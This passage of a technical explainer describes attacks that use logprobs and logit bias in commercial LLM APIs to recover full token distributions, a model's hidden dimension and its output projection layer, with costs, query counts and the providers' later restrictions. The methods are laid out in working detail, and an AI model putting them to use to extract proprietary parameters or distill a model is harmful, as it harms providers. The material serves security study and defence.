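In the toy vocabulary, suppose the customer adds 1.5 to the logits of "sofa" and "floor" and 4 to those of "roof" and "moon", and the API returns "roof". The biased logit of "roof" must then be at least as high as every other token's, which gives four inequalities. Without the biases, "roof" is at most 4 below "mat", at most 2.5 below "sofa" and "floor", and no lower than "moon". The customer collects these inequalities over many queries, works out the smallest and largest gap each token could have, and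 uses these ranges to choose the next set of biases.

Carlini and colleagues got better results with biases that gave every token a similar chance of winning than with the more obvious choice, which is to bias each token by the midpoint of its range. Midpoint biases make all the tokens come out roughly level, but those with wide ranges then win too often, and the customer learns less about the rest.

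Their tests compared the recovered logits with the true ones.

| Method | API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token, four tokens per query | Top 5 logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Five tokens per query | Top 5 logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of −1 | Top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | Text only | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
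| Many tokens, midpoint biases | Text only | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | Text only | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

The last column multiplies the measured rate by the vocabulary size. Roughly, 23 bits means agreement to one part in eight million, 18 bits to one part in 260,000, and 6.1 bits to one part in 70. For a token 10 logits below the top one, an error of one part in 70 would change its probability by about 15%. That is crude for copying a model exactly, but it might be good enough for training a student, because such a token contributes little to the loss.

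Without logprobs, the best attack needed about 15 times as many queries but kept most of its precision. The number of queries would be hard to reduce further. Each answer names only one token, so it carries limited information, and Carlini and colleagues used this limit to calculate a minimum number of queries. At 18 bits, with 300 biased tokens, their formula gives about 3.0 queries per logit, compared with the 3.7 they achieved. The formula assumes that logits are spread evenly over the whole range of the bias, which real logits aren't, so a method that exploited their actual spread might need fewer queries.

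The useful precision of a recovered logit depends on the model's arithmetic. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred from returned logprobs that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, which have 24 significant bits. They found that the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits. A BF16 logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of an eighth, so recovering it to 23 bits would give far more precision than the model computes.

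None of these methods can recover a logit that is too far below the highest one. Biases are limited to 100 in either direction, so a customer who works from text alone can close a gap of at most 200, by raising a token by 100 and lowering its strongest rivals by 100. This limit hardly mattered in practice, because for most models and the prompts that Carlini and colleagues used, every logit in the vocabulary was within 100 of the highest.

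### The price of one distribution

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of recovering full distributions from an API like that of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They assumed a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, five logprobs per answer and a maximum bias of 100. For the search without logprobs, they also assumed that the customer wanted each gap to within a millionth. They priced a batch of 4,096 distributions, and the costs below are per distribution.

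| Method | Additional assumption | API calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens per call | No rounding errors | 20,000 | $0.10 |
| Reference token | Same query always gets the same answer | 25,000 | $0.13 |
| Three tokens per call | Four copies of the model answer at random | 133,000 | $0.67 |
| Binary search without logprobs | One token at a time | 800,000 | $4.00 |

The figure of 20,000 is a best case because the formula behind it breaks down under a large bias. The 800,000 figure looks too low. It multiplies 100,000 tokens by eight, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the maximum bias to the precision (100 million). Binary search halves the range at each step, so the multiplier should be the base-2 logarithm, 26.6. On the same assumptions, that would take about 2.7 million calls and cost about $13. The balanced search of Carlini and colleagues needs far fewer calls than either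 figure, at somewhat lower precision.

These prices are also for very short prompts. Carlini and colleagues counted two tokens per query, one sent and one received, plus seven that gpt-3.5-turbo added to every request. They could use short prompts because they needed a variety of distributions and didn't care which text produced them. A distiller wants the distribution at positions inside real passages, and has to send the preceding text again with every query. If that text is 500 tokens long, the reference-token method requires sending 12.5 million tokens for one position. Providers also limit how fast a customer can send queries. At ten a second, 25,000 queries take about 42 minutes, and 370,000 take more than ten hours.

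Carlini and colleagues found a way to cover several positions with one query. The customer gives one token, x, the largest bias, so that the model writes it repeatedly. Four other tokens get a smaller bias that keeps them on the list but below x. Each repetition of x then reveals four logits at a new position, so ten repetitions would cut the number of queries per logit to a tenth. But these positions all follow a string of identical tokens, where a teacher's predictions are of little use for distillation.

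Until OpenAI removed the option in 2023, customers could combine two API settings to get logprobs at every position in a passage they sent, not only for newly generated text. This was more useful for distillation. If OpenAI had kept the option alongside logit bias, one set of queries could have covered a whole passage.

A distiller who doesn't need the whole tail can stop early. Finlayson's note describes how to find the most likely tokens in order by lowering the logits of those already seen, so that the API returns the next most likely ones. Suppose an API that returns the top 2 has given "mat" and "sofa", which together hold 87.7% of the probability. The distiller applies a bias of −100 to both and repeats the query. The API returns "floor" with 70.5% and "roof" with 25.9%. These are shares of the remaining 12.3%, so the original probabilities are 8.7% and 3.2%, and the 0.4% left over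 belongs to "moon". With five logprobs per answer and a limit of 300 biased tokens, the top 305 tokens would take 61 queries, compared with 25,000 for the full distribution. The results are less precise when the known tokens hold nearly all the probability, because the distiller has to find the small remainder by subtraction.

With the APIs of early 2024, a customer could in principle recover the teacher's exact distribution at any chosen position, up to the rounding of the returned numbers. Distillation was difficult because it needs distributions at so many positions. Someone with the weights would get the same 100,000 probabilities from one run of the model, along with the distributions at every earlier position in the passage. Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. could afford the queries because they needed only a few thousand distributions to study the output projection layer.

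## 2024: recovering the output projection layer

A few thousand distributions are enough to study the output projection layer, W, because all the logits at a position come from the few thousand numbers in the hidden state, g. In early 2024, Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. independently used this fact to measure the hidden dimension, d, of OpenAI models through the API. Carlini et al. also recovered W for two models, up to an ambiguity that no customer can remove. The same fact lets a distiller obtain full distributions with fewer queries.

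### Why all logits lie in d dimensions

The table shows a hypothetical model's logits for three prompts. The model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and it uses the first four rows of W from the earlier example.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (1, 2) | Prompt B, g = (2, 1) | Prompt C, g = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| sofa | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
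| floor | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| roof | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Someone who sees only the logits can notice that each number under C is twice the number under A minus the number under B. This happens because C's hidden state, (0, 3), is twice A's, (1, 2), minus B's, (2, 1), and multiplying by W preserves such relationships. Any pair of numbers is some combination of (1, 2) and (2, 1), so every column of logits this model can produce is a combination of columns A and B. The columns are points in four-dimensional space, but they all lie on a single plane.

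A model with hidden dimension d can only produce logits in a d-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space. Finlayson and colleagues call this subspace the model's image.

Carlini and colleagues state the result in terms of rank, which is the number of columns in a matrix that are not combinations of the others. Put the logits for n prompts side by side in a matrix Q, with V rows and n columns. Then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the n hidden states, and

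rank(Q) ≤ d, with rank(Q) = d if W and H both have rank d.

The inequality holds because W has only d columns, and a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than either factor. Equality requires at least d prompts whose hidden states span d dimensions. This condition nearly always holds for large models if the prompts are varied enough.

An API returns logprobs instead of logits, so each column is off by an unknown constant. Subtracting the column's average from every entry removes the constant. The subtraction is linear, so the adjusted columns still span at most d dimensions.

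### Finding d from singular values

A customer who doesn't know d can collect distributions until each new one is a linear combination of the earlier ones. Rounding errors prevent the combinations from ever being exact, so both groups put the distributions in the columns of a matrix and used its singular values. These measure how far the columns spread in a series of perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix.

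For the three columns above, the singular values are 6.50, 4.66 and 0, so d is 2. With slightly rounded logits, the third value would be tiny instead of zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest drop between consecutive singular values, measured as a ratio, and take its position as d.

The logits of slightly more than d tokens will almost always have the same rank as the logits of the whole vocabulary, so finding d takes far fewer queries than recovering W.

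### Why W is recovered only up to a d-by-d matrix

In the toy case, columns A and B can serve as an output layer, with rows (3, 3) for "mat", (2, 1) for "sofa", (1, 2) for "floor" and (0, 3) for "roof". Prompt C's hidden state must then be (2, −1) instead of (0, 3), and the logit of "roof" is still 0×2 + 3×(−1) = −3. The new matrix equals W·G, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states for A and B. The customer never sees those hidden states, so they can't undo G.

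Carlini and colleagues get a more precise estimate by using more than d prompts. They decompose Q into its singular values and directions, keep the d largest values with their directions, and multiply each direction by its singular value. The result is again W·G for some unknown d-by-d matrix G.

Part of this ambiguity can't be removed. If one model has hidden state g and output layer W, and another has hidden state S·g and output layer W·S⁻¹, their logits are identical. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which can't produce S·g for every S because they repeatedly rescale the hidden state to a standard length. But Carlini and colleagues proved that a transformer can produce it when S is a suitable rotation or reflection, if the weights of the earlier layers change to match. The two models would then answer every query identically, so no customer could tell which output layer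 was in use.

About half of the remaining ambiguity can be removed in principle. The rescaling places the hidden states on a sphere, and W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid whose shape a customer can work out from enough logits. Knowing that shape would reduce the unknown numbers in G from d² to about d²/2. However, finding it requires roughly d²/2 distributions, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of d. Carlini and colleagues managed it only for a model with 14 million parameters. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that the queries for gpt-3.5-turbo would cost more than $150,000. They roughly extrapolated that fitting the ellipsoid of a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors.

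A distiller loses nothing by having W·G instead of W. With correspondingly adjusted hidden states, both matrices give the same probabilities.

### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models whose weights were public, so they could check the results. They aligned the recovered layer with the real one using the d-by-d matrix that brought the two closest, then measured the remaining error per weight.

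| Model | True d | Recovered d | Error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The errors in the table are small compared with those of random starting weights, which would be off by about 0.02, more than 30 times the largest error listed. The recovered dimensions were within one of the true value for every model except GPT-2 Small. At its normal precision, that model's hidden states used only 757 of 768 directions. The other 11 appeared, with very small singular values, when the researchers ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic.

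The attack still worked when the researchers reduced the precision of LLaMA 7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. It recovered the same dimension with the same number of queries.

The singular values can also show whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the two common ways of rescaling the hidden state. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed offset that hides the reduction. Subtracting the average logits over all prompts cancels the offset, so the measured dimension falls by one. With RMSNorm, this subtraction leaves the dimension unchanged. The test correctly identified the type used in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA.

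### OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues write in a blog post that they had the idea in 2020 but saw no practical use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. OpenAI gave them permission to test five models available on 1 January 2024. They combined the reference-token method with the repeated-token trick, which covers several positions per query.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
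|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, two of the smallest GPT-3 models, for a total of $16. The error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. To protect the weights of the other three models, they didn't attempt full recovery on them. At OpenAI's request, they also didn't publish the dimensions of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they later deleted the data. The often-quoted estimate of under $2,000 to recover the layer from gpt-3.5-turbo applies to the instruct version; the chat version would have cost four times as much.

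For ada, collecting 1,024 distributions over about 50,000 tokens, at four tokens per query, would take about 12.8 million queries without the repeated-token trick. This is consistent with the fewer than 20 million queries that Carlini and colleagues report.

Finlayson and colleagues studied a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, between 1 and 19 February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 distributions and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted distributions can only raise the measured rank. About 500 corrupted distributions would account for the difference.

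The guess of 4,096 is less certain than the measurement, because many models have dimensions that aren't powers of two, including babbage-002 and two of the four original LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). OpenAI's confirmation to the other group doesn't establish the guess either, since the number is secret and the versions differed. From 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues inferred that the model might use around seven billion parameters for each token, as other models of that width do. They noted that the total could be much higher if only part of the network is active at a time.

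### Detecting changes to a model

The subspace also identifies a model, because two models with different output layers almost never share one. A customer who has recorded a model's subspace can therefore test whether a later distribution came from that model. Finlayson and colleagues tried this with versions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model saved at different points in training. A distribution from one version fitted that version's subspace but not those of the versions saved just before and after it.

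They suggest comparing the subspace and the logits for a fixed set of prompts over time:

| Logits | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A different hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed by a low-rank amount | Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to the weights |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

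The LoRA test is only a proposal, because they had no efficient algorithm for finding the low-rank change.

An auditor could use the same approach to catch a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence. A match would be strong evidence, but a mismatch would prove little, because slight fine-tuning can change the subspace. A match also doesn't prove where a distribution came from if someone has a motive to fake it. Anyone who has recovered a subspace can make up distributions that fit it, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 paper, but the ellipsoid is much harder to fake.

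Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should consider keeping this kind of access. Customers otherwise have little way of knowing when a model has changed, and letting them check would make providers more accountable. They thought the harm was small because learning d doesn't give competitors the model's parameters or improve their own models. Carlini and colleagues treated the same leak as a vulnerability and gave providers time to respond before they published. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in response.

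### What the layer is worth to a distiller

W is a small part of a large model. It has V × d parameters, and dividing that number by the model's nominal size gives W's approximate share.

| Model | V | d | Parameters in W | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 1.9% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |
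| Qwen3-8B | about 152,000 | 4,096 | about 620 million | about 8% |

W's share of the parameters is largest in small models with large vocabularies. Even there, over 90% of the parameters are outside W, including all those that process the prompt and compute g, without which W can't predict anything. A distiller could build a student around the recovered layer, but would still have to train the rest of the network to produce suitable hidden states. Any open model already has an output layer that works with the rest of its network.

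Someone who holds the model's weights can copy much more than W. In *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), the student replaces the teacher's attention, which combines information from different positions, with a mechanism that needs less compute. The student starts training with copies of the teacher's output layer, token embeddings, normalisation layers and the MLP blocks that process each position separately. These make up a large part of the teacher. Someone with only W could copy the output layer but none of the other parts.

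W can still be useful for rebuilding logits from hidden states. In the distillation system described in *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026), the teacher's server sends hidden states, and the training software converts them to logits. The hidden states for one run took up 67.86 gigabytes, compared with a calculated 1.50 terabytes for the logits. The hidden-state figure covers whole sequences, while the logit figure covers only the positions used for distillation, so the saving per position was probably more than 22-fold.

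Commercial APIs don't return hidden states. But because the hidden state determines the distribution, about d suitable numbers from the distribution should be enough to calculate the rest.

### Filling in a distribution from d + 1 log-probabilities

Finlayson and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. Collect the full distributions for d varied prompts. For each prompt, calculate every token's gap below a reference token.
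2. For a new prompt, obtain the logprobs of the reference token and d other tokens. These give d gaps.
3. Find the d multipliers that combine the stored gaps for those tokens into the new gaps. This means solving d linear equations with d unknowns.
4. Apply the same multipliers to the stored gaps of all the other tokens, then convert the results into probabilities.

In the toy vocabulary, suppose the customer already has full distributions for prompts A and B and uses "mat" as the reference token. The stored gaps for "sofa", "floor" and "roof" are 1, 2 and 3 under A, and 2, 1 and 0 under B. For prompt C, the API gives logprobs of −0.72 for "mat", −0.72 for "sofa" and −3.72 for "floor", so the new gaps are 0 and 3. If x and y are the multipliers for A and B, then

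x + 2y = 0 and 2x + y = 3

The solution is x = 2 and y = −1. The gap for "roof" is therefore 2×3 − 1×0 = 6, and its logprob is −6.72. With only one token missing, the customer could have found the same answer by subtracting the known probabilities from 1. In a real vocabulary, the equations would give the logprob of each of about 96,000 missing tokens, whereas subtraction would give only their total probability.

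The rule requires d + 1 logprobs because one serves as the reference. Finlayson and colleagues loosely give the count as d, while Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) give d + 1 in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Using the higher estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's dimension, they put its requirement at around 4,600 logprobs instead of the full 100,277.

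If the chosen tokens' rows of W are independent enough, the d gaps are the hidden state g in different coordinates, equal to g multiplied by an unknown d-by-d matrix. A customer who obtains the gaps therefore has the same information about the final layer as the training software in the RSOD system, but none about the earlier layers.

The choice of tokens matters. If some have almost the same row in W, or rows that are nearly combinations of others, their gaps add little information and small errors become large ones. Nazir and colleagues trained a network to recover hidden prompts, as Morris and colleagues had done with full distributions, and got better results from d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than from the first d in the vocabulary. On prompts to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, a network given the shortened distribution recovered 27.0% exactly, compared with 26.6% for one given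 all 32,000 logprobs. This suggests that the shortened distribution kept the useful information, although the two networks received their inputs in different forms. Researchers measured the rule's accuracy on real models directly in 2026.

An ordinary top-k list is far too short for this method. Twenty logprobs give 19 equations, while a model with d = 4,096 has 4,096 unknowns. The customer still needs logit bias, or some other way to choose which tokens the API returns.

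### A billion training positions

A distiller would have to repeat the procedure at every position in the training text. The calculation below assumes a vocabulary of 100,000, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and an API that returns five logprobs, including one for the reference token. Nobody has run such an experiment.

Each position takes 25,000 calls without the shortcut and 4,096 / 4 = 1,024 with it. To use the shortcut, the distiller must first collect 4,096 full distributions once, which takes 4,096 × 25,000 = 102.4 million calls. For comparison, the table includes the top 5 logprobs returned with generated text, assuming 1,000 tokens per call, and the top 305, which take 61 calls per position by the method described earlier.

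| What the distiller collects | Calls per position | Calls for a billion positions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5, returned with generated text | 0.001 | 1 million |
| Top 305 | 61 | 61 billion |
| Full distribution, with the shortcut | 1,024 | 1.02 trillion |
| Full distribution, without the shortcut | 25,000 | 25 trillion |

The shortcut reduces the number of calls by a factor of about 24, close to V divided by d. The initial 102.4 million calls add only 0.01% to the total. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could collect those distributions and publish them for everyone else, although they would become useless if the provider changed W. Their table gives 800 calls per new distribution instead of 1,024 because it assumes the faster but numerically fragile method, which covers five new tokens per call.

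A trillion calls is still impractical, because at ten calls a second they would take more than 3,000 years. At the short-prompt prices used by Finlayson and colleagues, about $5 per million calls, the total would be $5 million with the shortcut and $125 million without it. With 500 tokens of preceding text in each call, the distiller would send about 500 trillion tokens to learn from one billion. Someone who holds the weights would need to run the model only a million times, once for each 1,000-token passage.

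The shortcut looks more practical for small training runs. The RSOD run used about 2.9 million positions. Collecting that many full distributions through such an API would take 3 billion calls with the shortcut and 73 billion without it. The 3 billion calls would cost about $15,000 at the short-prompt price, and far more with longer prompts. They would take over nine years at ten calls a second, so the distiller would need a much higher rate limit.

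For most distillers, the better comparison is probably with the top 305. The shortcut takes about 17 times as many calls and adds the exact probabilities of tokens whose combined probability is usually very small. A student may or may not benefit from those.

### How dangerous the researchers thought it was

Carlini and colleagues wrote that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer. They considered the result important because no one had previously extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed transformer. They explain in their blog post that most people, including themselves, had dismissed precise model extraction as impractical. They left open whether such attacks were a greater threat to providers than ordinary distillation.

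They saw more risk in later attacks that could make use of W. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) soon explored one, simulating an attacker who uses the recovered layer to judge whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The ambiguity in W might also be easier to resolve for models that store each weight in four or eight bits, because few choices of G would give a matrix whose entries are all permitted values. Finding the right G is a very hard problem in general, though perhaps not in every case.

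Carlini and colleagues answered "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could be extended to the whole model. The method depends on the last step being a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers contain nonlinear operations, and even one of these breaks the argument. Finlayson and colleagues were also not very worried about the cheaper route to full distributions, because they thought it only made known threats more efficient. The arithmetic for a billion positions supports their view on large-scale distillation, at least at 2024 prices and rate limits.

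## How providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias, 2023 to 2026

Researchers recovered full distributions and output projection layers (W) by combining API settings that reveal much less on their own. OpenAI and Google responded mainly by separating those settings, and OpenAI later withheld log-probabilities for its strongest model. Some of these restrictions protect W but do little to stop distillation.

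### Logprobs for the customer's own text

OpenAI's completions endpoint has a setting called echo, which returns the prompt along with the model's continuation. Customers who turned on both echo and logprobs used to get logprobs for the prompt's tokens too, so they could score any text with one call. For the passage "The cat slept on the mat", the API would report how probable "mat" was after the first five words and which alternatives were likely, and it would do the same for the earlier positions.

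Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI ended this combination in 2023 but still allowed either setting alone. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues date the change to around September in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024). The change can't have been a response to the attack on W, because Carlini and colleagues didn't realise until October that their idea would work on commercial APIs.

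The change removed prompt logprobs, so customers could no longer directly score text they supplied, a step that on-policy distillation requires. It also affected developers who weren't trying to copy a model, because tools such as cappr use the same kind of scoring to choose between fixed answers. These developers now have to let the model write its own answer and read the logprobs of that answer.

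The API still returned the top 5 logprobs for every token the model generated, so off-policy distillation on text the teacher generated was unaffected. Customers could also still use logit bias to move a chosen token into the top 5. Hayase and colleagues used this to reconstruct the score of a supplied text, at a higher cost, until OpenAI changed how the bias worked.

### Logit bias stops changing the list

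Carlini and colleagues had a working attack in November 2023. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable and several others whose APIs might be open to a variant. According to the researchers' blog post, Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

They describe both changes as limits on queries that combine logprobs with logit bias. It is unconfirmed whether Google rejected such queries or accepted them and ignored the bias. After OpenAI's change, according to Hayase and colleagues, the bias no longer affected the tokens in top_logprobs, the field that lists the most likely alternatives. The table shows the effect on the five-token example when the API returns the top 2.

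| Bias sent with the query | List before the change | List after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | "mat" −0.4445, "sofa" −1.4445 | "mat" −0.4445, "sofa" −1.4445 |
| +6 on "moon" | "moon" −0.45, "mat" −1.45 | "mat" −0.4445, "sofa" −1.4445 |
| −100 on "mat" and "sofa" | "floor" −0.35, "roof" −1.35 | "mat" −0.4445, "sofa" −1.4445 |
| −1 on "moon" | "mat" −0.4418, "sofa" −1.4418 | "mat" −0.4445, "sofa" −1.4445 |

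The biased queries in the earlier examples each revealed something about tokens below the top 2. After the change, all four queries return the same list, so comparing them reveals nothing about those tokens.

The customer still sees the top-k logprobs and can work out the combined probability of all other tokens by subtraction. The bias also still affects which token the model writes. Carlini and colleagues say that the restriction makes their attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. They estimate that having logit bias and logprobs in the same query made the attack ten times cheaper.

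For distillation, the loss of the capability in the third row probably mattered most, because the cheap way to collect the top 305 tokens depended on pushing known tokens off the list. After March 2024, customers could no longer lengthen the list this way, so k was limited to the maximum OpenAI set.

OpenAI's API returned at most five log-probabilities per token position at the end of 2023, and its reference page of October 2026 gives a maximum of 20. On models that support the setting, a distiller therefore gets a longer list from an ordinary call than in early 2024, but can no longer use logit bias to find the log-probabilities of tokens outside that list.

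### Other defences and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences, each with some drawback. The simplest is to remove logit bias. Anthropic had never offered it, and so was not vulnerable to the attack. But removing it would stop developers from using it to make a model follow a required format, or to imitate fine-tuning by shifting the model's probabilities as it generates text.

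A provider could instead replace the bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not produce. Developers could still ban a word, but not make one slightly more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues say this would prevent their attack. However, blocking a token has the same effect as giving it a bias of −100. The provider would have to calculate the returned logprobs before applying the block-list. Otherwise, developers could block the top tokens to reveal lower-ranked ones, as in the third row of the table.

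Forbidding bias and logprobs in the same query is a smaller restriction. It mainly affects developers who want to steer a model and also measure its confidence. OpenAI allows both in one query, but the logprobs it returns describe the model before the bias is applied. If a developer uses a bias to correct a classifier that picks "complaint" too often, the labels will reflect the correction, but the confidence scores will still be those of the uncorrected model.

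Adding random noise to the logits would make precise recovery harder but also make the model less useful. In the five-token example, "mat" is one logit above "sofa". Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each logit would put "sofa" ahead of "mat" about 24% of the time, even at a temperature of zero. Carlini and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on noise. Noise would probably hinder distillation less than it hinders an attack on W, because random errors mostly cancel over millions of training positions.

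A provider could also limit how many biased queries a customer may send for each prompt. Finding the hidden dimension, d, takes at least d logits per prompt. If each query reveals at most five, a limit of 800 queries exposes no more than 4,000 logits, which is too few for a model with d = 4,096. But this defence is awkward to run:

- The limit can't depend on the model's hidden dimension, or the limit itself would give it away.
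- The provider has to keep a record of the prompts that customers have sent.
- A customer could spread queries over several accounts, so the provider would have to pool records across customers, which creates privacy risks.

Even then, a limit of 800 would not have stopped anyone from collecting the top 305 tokens in 61 calls.

Providers could look for suspicious query patterns instead of restricting the API for everyone. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often defeated such detectors in other areas of machine learning. A detector could also flag honest customers who send many similar queries, such as a company sorting a million support emails.

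The remaining proposals change the model instead of the API. One makes the hidden dimension look larger than it is:

1. After training, the provider adds extra columns to W, at right angles to the existing ones.
2. The provider makes these columns small enough to have no material effect on predictions, but large enough to look like a real part of the layer.
3. Each time the model runs, the software adds random numbers to the end of the hidden state, one for each extra column.

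Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. The probabilities stay almost the same, so honest users would barely notice the difference, and neither would someone distilling the model. The method conceals the model's true hidden dimension, which is a trade secret for some companies, but not what the model has learned.

The other proposal would remove the low-dimensional structure by splitting the output layer into two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The intermediate vector would have to be longer than the vocabulary, or the logits would still lie in a smaller subspace. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second matrix would hold more than ten billion numbers, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary W with d = 4,096. The provider would have to do the extra computation for every token, which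 would probably mean higher prices or slower responses for customers.

This design would also defeat Finlayson and colleagues' shortcut for filling in a distribution from d + 1 logprobs. It would not hide the probabilities, so a distiller with enough queries could still collect them token by token if the API allowed it. The proposals that limit the returned logprobs affect distillation most directly.

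### Logprobs disappear from reasoning models

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, none of the company's reasoning models had returned logprobs since the first one, o1-preview.

Another thread, *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, quotes documentation that lists logprobs, logit bias and temperature among the settings these models didn't support. The user who quoted it was working with an API version dated December 2024. Customers could still see the model's text, but they had neither the logprobs nor the logit bias that the 2023 and 2024 methods required.

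The exclusion inconvenienced ordinary developers. One had to remove logprobs from an application when moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and asked for another way to score confidence. Someone replied in the same thread that GPT-5 Chat, a non-reasoning version, returned no logprobs either. If that is right, OpenAI was not withholding logprobs only to protect hidden reasoning.

OpenAI partly restored logprobs with GPT-5.1 (version date November 2025). The API returned them if customers turned reasoning off by setting its effort to "none". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, forum users describe tests on GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex and 5.4. All four models returned the logprob of the chosen token, but most initially gave a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

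These errors look more like faults than policy, because the users expected models that deliberately exclude log-probabilities to return a clear message, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", rather than a generic server error. However, user tests only show how an API behaved on the day of the test.

GPT-5.1 supported logprobs, but according to a report in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, it returned an empty list of them when the developer also required the answer to fit a fixed format, while GPT-4.1 returned them normally. Fixed formats are common in classification, one of the main legitimate uses of logprobs.

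OpenAI removed the option again with GPT-6 Astra, which supports neither logprobs nor a reasoning effort of "none", according to the 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Customers also can't change Astra's temperature or its top_p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2024 that sampling settings such as temperature might leak information about logits. OpenAI gives no reasons in the entry, so the change may have been unrelated to security.

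OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, on 29 September. According to OpenAI's guide, reasoning can't be turned off in this model either. Since the GPT-6 models accept the logprob settings only when reasoning is off, GPT-6.1 Sol presumably returns no logprobs. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Their changelog entry doesn't mention logprobs, so it's unconfirmed whether these models support them.

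OpenAI also plans to shut down the older models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on 23 October 2026, according to its reference page. These include gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version whose hidden dimension Finlayson and colleagues estimated. As of early October, OpenAI had not announced shutdown dates for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or their mini versions.

A distiller who wants OpenAI's logprobs therefore has to use a weaker teacher. GPT-5.4 is the newest model that returned alternative tokens in the forum tests, and it returns them only with reasoning off. A student trained on those logprobs learns how the model answers without reasoning, which may differ considerably from how it answers with it.

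### Google makes logprobs available again

In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Gemini 1.5 Flash user reported reaching a daily limit after three calls with logprobs turned on. According to the error message, the user had to remove logprobs from the request or try again the next day. A limit this low prevents anyone from collecting a large training set, but the user also found the feature unusable for ordinary work. Others in the thread kept asking Google for an update.

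Carlini and colleagues had predicted that public demand would make logit information hard to hide permanently. In July 2025, Dong announced that Google was officially introducing logprobs in the Gemini API on Vertex AI, its platform for business customers. In Dong's example, the model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral, with these illustrative results.

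| Label | Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% |

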